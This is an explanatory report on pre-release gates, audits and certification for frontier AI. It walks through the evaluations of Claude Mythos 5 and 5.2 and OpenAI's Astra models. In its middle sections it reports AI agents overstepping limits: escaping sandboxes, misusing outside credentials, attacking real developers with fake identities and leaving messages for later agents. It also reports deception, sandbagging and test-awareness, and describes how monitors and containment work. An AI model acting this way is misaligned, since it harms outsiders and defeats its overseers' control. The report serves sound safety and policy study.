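# Pre-deployment gates and certification for advanced AI systems

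## What stands between a model and its release

A pre-deployment gate is a step that an AI model, or a product built on one, must pass before release. It may be required by law, by a contract, or only by the company's own policy. Other industries have had such steps for decades. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Gates for AI are recent and differ a great deal between China, the European Union and the United States. Some of the most discussed ones are voluntary.

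Much of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. The developer is the company that trains such a model. A deployer is anyone who uses it in a product or an organisation, often knowing little about how the developer built it.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a new language model to draft discharge summaries and answer doctors' questions about doses. The model will occasionally leave an allergy out of a summary. Before the hospital starts using it, someone should measure how often that happens, and someone should certify that the rate is low enough. If a patient is harmed anyway, someone has to pay. Pre-deployment gates differ largely in who does these jobs and whether anyone does them.

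### Who measures, who certifies, who pays

The developer will have tested the model before release, but is unlikely to have tested it on this hospital's notes. Hadfield and Clark (2023) write in *Regulatory Markets* that a language model's engineers cannot test it for every use buyers will find, and that buyers may know too little about the design to foresee how it could go wrong. The hospital could run its own trial on old records, with doctors marking the errors. A large teaching hospital might manage that, but a small one probably lacks the staff. This is one reason Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want buyers to share independent assessments of frontier models instead of each attempting its own.

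The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI in 2026. It certifies hospitals rather than individual AI products, and its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. A certified hospital should therefore have people and procedures for catching an allergy that the model leaves out, but the Joint Commission has not checked how often the model does this.

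The US Food and Drug Administration regulates the product itself, but only if it legally counts as a medical device, and some hospital software does not. The FDA (2026) is still working out how to treat devices that run on generative AI. In August it issued a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

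Some of that lobbying is about who is responsible for harm. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is a decent argument about who should evaluate the devices, but a weaker one about who should pay damages, since the hospital chose the tool and decided how closely its doctors would check the output. In any case, courts award damages, and they will ask whether the hospital took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what reasonable care means when an organisation deploys frontier AI, so a hospital could act sensibly today and still look negligent later. An independent audit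 would at least document what the hospital knew when it made its decision. Insurance may not cover the damages, because some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, licence

People use these words loosely. It helps to ask of each one who decides, and what follows from a failure.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the model is released. If the hospital's trial finds a missing allergy in one summary out of fifty, the rollout stops only if somebody with the power to stop it thinks one in fifty is too many.

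An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices, using evidence that the public cannot see. The auditor confirms whether specific claims are true, such as how much computing power a training run used, which Brundage and colleagues call verification. The auditor also evaluates the company's systems and practices against a standard. The auditor decides what goes into the report, but the response is up to its readers. After a bad report, managers may fix the fault, a buyer may decide not to buy, or nothing may happen.

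Audits also vary in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this visible. At the lowest level, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, so for now even a clean audit relies a fair amount on the developer's word.

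Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or company meets a stated standard. The International Accreditation Forum explained in *What is certification?* (2021) that only a third party can certify under ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for this vocabulary. Conformity assessment is the broader term, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists the supplier, the purchaser, an independent body and the government as possible assessors. So a developer can assess its own product but not certify it. A company that fails a voluntary certification can still sell its product without the badge.

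Under licensing, also called preclearance, it is illegal to release a model without a public authority's permission. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). Voluntary certification could use the same test and standard, but the law would not require it for release.

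### Where a gate can attach

The earliest gate would come before training. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a licence to develop a frontier model as well as a licence to deploy one. To get the development licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a training run. They found precedents in the special certificates for experimental aircraft and in the US programme that makes people register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. The main reason to start so early is that someone can steal or leak a model long before its developer means to release it. But officials at this gate can inspect only the laboratory and the plan, because the model does not exist yet. They must guess what it will be able to do, and Anderljung and colleagues stress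 that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

Staff and hired testers then use a model inside the company for some time before the public sees it. A developer may never sell some models, and instead use them to invent things and sell the inventions. A gate at public release misses all of this internal use, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover it.

Most people probably picture the gate at public release. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, place their "model audit" there, after initial training and before release. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, this is also the last chance to stop it, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A model that stays on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw but also easier to change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can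 become misleading within days or weeks.

But the hospital will probably buy software from a vendor rather than use the model directly. The vendor will have written instructions for the model, connected it to patient records and designed the screen on which a doctor reads the summary. Any of these could cause an allergy to go missing. Mökander and colleagues therefore add audits of applications and of how the developer governs itself, with the findings at each level informing the others. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying frontier model.

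A gate can also apply to a particular use of a model, so a hospital might have approval to use it for discharge summaries but not for dosing advice. The FDA's discussion paper includes such a scheme, which sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, supports the scheme but suggests refinements in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

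### What makes a gate binding

A test becomes a gate only if skipping it costs the developer something. There are six main ways to arrange that.

| Means | Who can hold up the release | Cost of going ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | A public authority | The release is illegal |
| Compulsory filing | Nobody, unless the authority may reject the filing | A penalty for not filing |
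| Waiting period with government access | The government, until the period ends | A breach of law or of an agreement |
| Access to a market | The authority that polices that market | No lawful sales there, though perhaps elsewhere |
| A buyer's or insurer's requirement | The buyer or insurer, for its own contract | No contract, or no cover |
| Company policy | The company's own managers | Embarrassment, and legal trouble if a law backs the policy |

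Anderljung and colleagues mainly distinguish between requiring permission before a release and punishing a company afterwards. A supervisor that can only fine a company after a bad release does not run a gate, because it cannot block the release. The threat of a fine still matters, because without it companies could ignore a duty to file documents.

Some arrangements fall between the rows of the table. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they assess and reduce the gravest risks. This is close to a filing duty, with the public as the recipient. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares these laws with others. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to models before release, but only for companies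 that choose to take part.

A buyer can require an independent audit without any new law. The hospital in the running example could refuse any model that lacks one. But a single hospital has little influence over a large developer, while a government that buys for a whole health service or an army has much more. Brundage and colleagues therefore urge governments to write audits into their procurement rules, with the strictest requirements in health and defence.

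Company policy is the quickest gate to set up and the easiest to change. Twenty leading AI companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen at the launch in May 2024 and four later, but each still applies its own framework. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

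### History: the licensing debate of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to create a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also made the request in writing to NTIA, suggesting that developers could need a licence for models likely to prove more capable than any already shown to be safe. That July, Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a paper setting out increasingly strict options, from voluntary certification, through a supervisor with power to punish, to licensing. They expected voluntary certification to fall short, but did not call for immediate licensing because they thought the burden on the systems of 2023 might be out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that early rules would become difficult to change, that regulators would know less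 than the companies they regulated, and that the paperwork would favour established firms.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI. They argued that legislatures cannot turn goals into technical rules fast enough, and that industry bodies that write the rules instead end up making value judgements that belong to elected governments. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome, such as a tolerable rate of dangerous omissions in AI-written hospital discharge summaries. Private regulators earn a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. The AI vendor must then buy the services of one of them, which might sample summaries automatically and penalise failures, and the government audits the regulators. Competition is supposed to produce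 better tools for oversight, but it could as easily reward the most lenient regulator, because the vendor chooses. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's check of outcomes to prevent that. The check looks workable for missing allergies, which someone can count, but much shakier for a rare catastrophe, where there may be no rate to observe until it is too late. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the idea as one of its largest sources of inspiration.

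The objections to licensing were already familiar when NTIA reported in March 2024 on the comments it had collected. The agency saw promise in voluntary certification if it was rigorous and independent, but thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems. It recorded strong support from some commenters for licensing high-risk foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), but did not endorse the idea. Engine, which represents startups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around the big companies. ICLE feared that requiring permission would delay even the correction of errors in products already on sale. In the hospital, that would mean waiting for approval to fix the missing allergies. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, wanted companies to prove their products harmless first. NTIA concluded that governments must weigh the value of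 requiring proof in advance against that of keeping the market easy to enter. Politics then moved away from licensing. In May 2025 Altman returned to Congress and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Legislators in New York and California included mandatory outside evaluation in their frontier bills but removed it before the bills became law, CSIS found, while Illinois kept it.

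## What tests can show: the evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

Regulators, private verifiers and developers' own managers will all rely heavily on test results when they decide whether a system passes a gate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are a good case for judging how informative such results are, because Anthropic and several outside bodies have published a lot about them, including things that went badly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, each with a system card, a long document that describes the company's pre-release tests and the conclusions it drew from them.

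*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has some of those protections lifted, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. A certificate for "the model" would therefore have to specify which of the two it covered.

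### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its best performance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, Mythos 5 was far better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as turning software flaws into working attacks, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The company treated Mythos 5 as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

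A model that succeeds on such a test, for example by breaking into a simulated network, has shown that it can do the task. Failure is harder to interpret. The testers may have had poor tools or given up early, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. So a certifier could conclude at most that a competent team, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, could not get the model to do the dangerous thing. That is still valuable, because if a model really cannot help with a weapon, it doesn't matter much who uses it or whether the safeguards hold.

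The certifier also needs to know the pass mark in advance. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had specialist teams work with the model in two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that outsiders could not tell what numbers would have shown that it had. A company can run its own policy on that kind of judgement, but it is a poor basis for a certificate because a second certifier could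 reach the opposite decision from the same numbers.

Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model work. Fable 5's main protections are classifiers, separate programs that look for requests on dangerous topics and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's staff, outside testers and bounty hunters then tried to get past the classifiers. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

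A good result here means those particular attackers failed in the time they had. After launch there will be more attackers with more time, and one of them can publish a method that works. The classifiers also run on Anthropic's systems, so a thief who copied the model's trained parameters would not face them.

Behaviour tests check for things the model does wrong without being asked to, such as leaving an allergy out of a discharge summary. To assess Mythos 5, Anthropic collected reports from pilot users, reviewed training data, ran automated audits over many invented situations and examined the model's internal activity. It judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping. Anthropic still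 rated the overall alignment risk, the danger from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as low.

The clearest behavioural results come from a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an AI agent away from the rest of a network. Anthropic counted how often the model used credentials (passwords or access keys) or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also includes the improvement in its headline.

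A drop that large is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in scenarios like these. The tests don't measure the rate in ordinary work, because most real tasks don't put an agent in a sandbox with a hole in it. But 3.1% is not small for an agent that works all day. If 100 tasks each offered the same opening and the model's choices were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be above 95%.

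### The July 2026 incident

Seven weeks after Mythos 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had given AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

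Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The same rate should not be expected among customers, because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the model's full capabilities. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The prompt is only part of the explanation, because the agent sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

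Both Anthropic and UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 before launch. Anthropic had warned of reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The failure was of this kind, but its severity was new, and UK AISI wrote that it had not anticipated such severity. In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber testing. The size of that change is unclear because the summary of the Mythos 5 card had already used the word "low". A certificate issued in June would still have rested on evidence that was out of date by August, so the issuer needs a way to reopen it.

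The incident also showed that testing can be dangerous. The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, but general network monitoring did not raise an alarm until 28 July. UK AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation. Once staff looked into the alarm, they contained the problem within about an hour.

Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic described four incidents in cyber evaluations that an outside partner had built. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. UK AISI also scanned around 40,000 of its old evaluation transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

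UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In its October follow-up, UK AISI (2026) insisted that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That seems right, but a tester who cuts off the internet learns less about what an attacker with internet access could do. And if the law had made releases wait for UK AISI's cyber tests, a pause this long would have forced officials to choose between delaying models and allowing their release untested.

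### How much a run of clean trials proves

Even if all 43 of the Mythos 5 runs had been clean, they would have fallen far short of proving that the model does not do this sort of thing.

Let *p* be the true chance of a failure in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

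(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This value is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
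|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

With 43 clean runs the bound is about 7%. The true rate might of course be zero, and the test cannot tell the difference.

Whether a given bound is good enough depends on the harm. A hospital that checked 3,000 AI-written summaries and found no missing allergies could be fairly confident that the model omits an allergy from fewer than one summary in a thousand, which may be better than doctors do. But if the failure is an attack on a stranger's computer, one in a thousand is terrible for a model with millions of users. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million long agent tasks without a failure, and nobody is going to run that many before each release.

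The rule of three also assumes that one trial does not affect another, and the July incident broke that assumption. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine bad Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, and calculating a margin of error as though they were would overstate the precision of the estimate.

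Repeated attempts at certification cause two other problems. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. If a developer could submit ten equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. And if the developer trains each new version on the scenarios the last one failed, a clean result on those scenarios is little evidence of how the model would do on others. A certifier can reduce both problems by keeping some scenarios secret and recording every attempt.

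### When the model suspects a test

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. That has become doubtful with recent models, because they often recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. When UK AISI ran alignment tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

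A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and a cautious model might wonder the same thing in real use. Still, these suspicions could severely weaken the statistics. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 clean trials, a sceptic might accept only the other 40 as evidence about behaviour in normal use. The upper bound would then rise from 0.3% to about 7%. Even those 40 are doubtful evidence, since a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

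To investigate this, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, review transcripts from the automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) drew attention to these results.

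In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic published how often the model suspected it was being tested, but little or nothing about how this affected its behavior. It matters whether the model would have behaved worse, better or the same without the suspicion. If it would have behaved the same, the test results can be taken at face value, even with a suspicion rate of 96%. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, does at least ask for this consistency.

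The difference is hard to measure. Comparing transcripts with and without signs of suspicion doesn't settle it, because the most contrived scenarios probably arouse the most suspicion and may also be the most likely to elicit misbehavior. A better experiment is to suppress the internal signs of awareness and rerun the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, although this might change other things too. Testers can also use material from real work. The hospital has an advantage over UK AISI here, because a trial on old patient notes looks just like the job.

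The July incident suggests that a model can behave worse in a test than it would afterwards, although people usually worry about the reverse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A model might therefore attack in a test because it thinks no real people will suffer.

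But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse for attacking than a cause. They found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible for certifiers, because a model that convinces itself that a real person is simulated could do so outside a test too.

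UK AISI found that, in the same replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognizing tests. The same two explanations are possible for the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox.

Much of what testers know about whether a model suspects it is being tested comes from reading its reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning is becoming harder to read. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from companies, government, charities and universities to examine how audits before deployment, and monitoring and investigation afterwards, may become more difficult.

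### Short windows and limited access

Outside testers also have only the time and information the developer gives them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release (METR 2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep training the model after that date, but a certificate based on such a test would apply only to a version that customers never received, unless someone checked that the later changes didn't matter.

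METR had API access to Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one model-training task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For a broader view, METR refers readers to a later report for which it had much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, that report's main estimate was that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. The speedup estimate is compatible with METR's earlier finding but bears much more directly on that threshold, and METR could not have reached it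 by sending prompts to a model.

Short testing windows are most limiting when each trial is long. A tester can put thousands of short questions to a model in an afternoon, while an agent may need hours for a single hacking exercise. With 43 runs, a tester has only about a 4% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs. More staff and computers help with that problem, but not with faults that emerge only over weeks of use or only when many copies of a model come across each other's work.

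Sometimes the tester gets no access. Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release, the first time it had left the institute out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Company policy determines the contracts that govern such access.

### What imperfect tests still catch

A test does not have to be perfect to catch a bad model. Mythos 5 misused outside credentials in 39% of scenarios. At that rate, a tester who tries ten independent scenarios has a better than 99% chance of seeing the misuse at least once. At Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1%, ten scenarios would miss it about 73% of the time, but a hundred would miss it only about 4% of the time. Testing on this scale costs little compared with training a frontier model.

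Capability tests are particularly reliable for this purpose. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A model cannot complete such an attack by luck or by behaving well because it suspects a test, so evaluation awareness does little to weaken a positive result. However, a model that recognized the test could still hold back and produce a false negative.

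One could also count the July incident as a success for testing, as UK AISI does, since it revealed the behaviour before more capable models had spread widely. The test deserves only partial credit, because a network alarm detected the behaviour, which the exercise had not been designed to measure.

A certifier can therefore conclude more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model attacks strangers in a test, the certifier has a strong reason to refuse it, whatever the model believed at the time. If it behaves well, the certifier can vouch only for that version, with its safeguards in a stated configuration, on tasks similar to those in the test. That may be nearly everything a buyer needs to know about a model used for discharge summaries at one hospital, but it doesn't cover most of what a general-purpose agent with internet access and millions of users will do.

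## Company release decisions and outside evaluators

Test results like those for Mythos go first to the company that built the model, and its managers usually decide how to respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how one leading developer now makes these decisions.

OpenAI tightened its process after an accident in July. During a hacking evaluation in a closed research environment, its models got past the controls that should have isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A gate at public release would not have applied to that model.

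### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before moving it from research to use by its own staff, and again before releasing it to customers.

In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model to behave as intended, so it relies on containment and monitoring. One layer restricts what the model may access, a second isolates its work from the underlying computer, and a third cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Campbell (2026) reported the internet cutoff in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. Monitors cover everything a frontier model produces. If a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, it stops the job and alerts security staff.

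These controls are heavy, even though no customer can use the model, because it has not finished its safety training and researchers sometimes run it on a much larger scale than customers do. 日本時事新聞 mentions 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and nobody can read each step of such work as it happens.

OpenAI would eventually like to have a safety case for each large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already write them. For a training run, the argument might begin with the claim that the model cannot reach the internet, and cite the three layers and a record of failed attempts to break them. It would then have to address the possibility that all three fail, perhaps by showing how quickly a monitor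 would notice and staff could stop the job. Reviewers can challenge each step separately, which they can't do with a general assurance that the company is being careful. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls such arguments "an aspirational north star". In the meantime, the company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by repeated trial and scoring.

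The review before staff use is arguably the more important of the two, because a model that passes it leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors would catch it if it didn't. A model that writes a plan to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing anything down. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Using real work partly addresses the problem of models recognising tests.

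Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools, and reviews alerts from staff use. It publishes the results in a system card, and also gives its most capable models to outside testers. After release, AI agents and human investigators search across accounts for people who use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or who copy its abilities into their own models. The process focuses mostly on severe harm, so a hospital using the model would still need its own trial.

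OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation rather than to the company's management, oversees these decisions and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information on many other occasions. The committee has therefore tried to delay releases, but two requests are limited evidence of how it uses its power.

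### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved search exploited a flaw in the setup of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

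OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, through a central system called the Control Room. This works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, the output of frontier models in research also stops. But a faster halt doesn't shorten the time before somebody gives the order, and some of those two and a half hours in September presumably went on working out what the agent had done. The automatic stop should help more, at least with failures that monitors can recognise.

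This was the second interruption in two months. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the top level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework.

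It's hard to say whether the pauses were long enough, because there is no agreed standard for ending one. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes a long literature search that found no numbers and no solid account of what must be true before work resumes. The usual wording is that risk must fall to an "acceptable level", without specifying what level is acceptable. The post makes one real exception, for the security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting a model's parameters from theft. It also discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, but leaves open what counts as adequate for each capability. OpenAI's restart in October followed a specific repair, which is a decent criterion for a network vulnerability but less useful for a problem with the model's behaviour.

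### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework. A suitably equipped Astra could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The framework allows the release of such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the Critical level it requires these safeguards during development too.

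OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A company can still sell a model that has a dangerous skill by using classifiers and customer vetting to restrict that skill. Deception is harder to contain this way because monitors rely partly on what the model writes about its own actions.

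OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up a launch by shelving the earlier model but remained among the leading developers.

OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or it may only have trained a model that does better on the same tests. A pass mark published in advance, together with both models' scores, would at least let outsiders check that the standard had not changed.

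### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month. The two companies have carried out their promises differently.

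Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR staff have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

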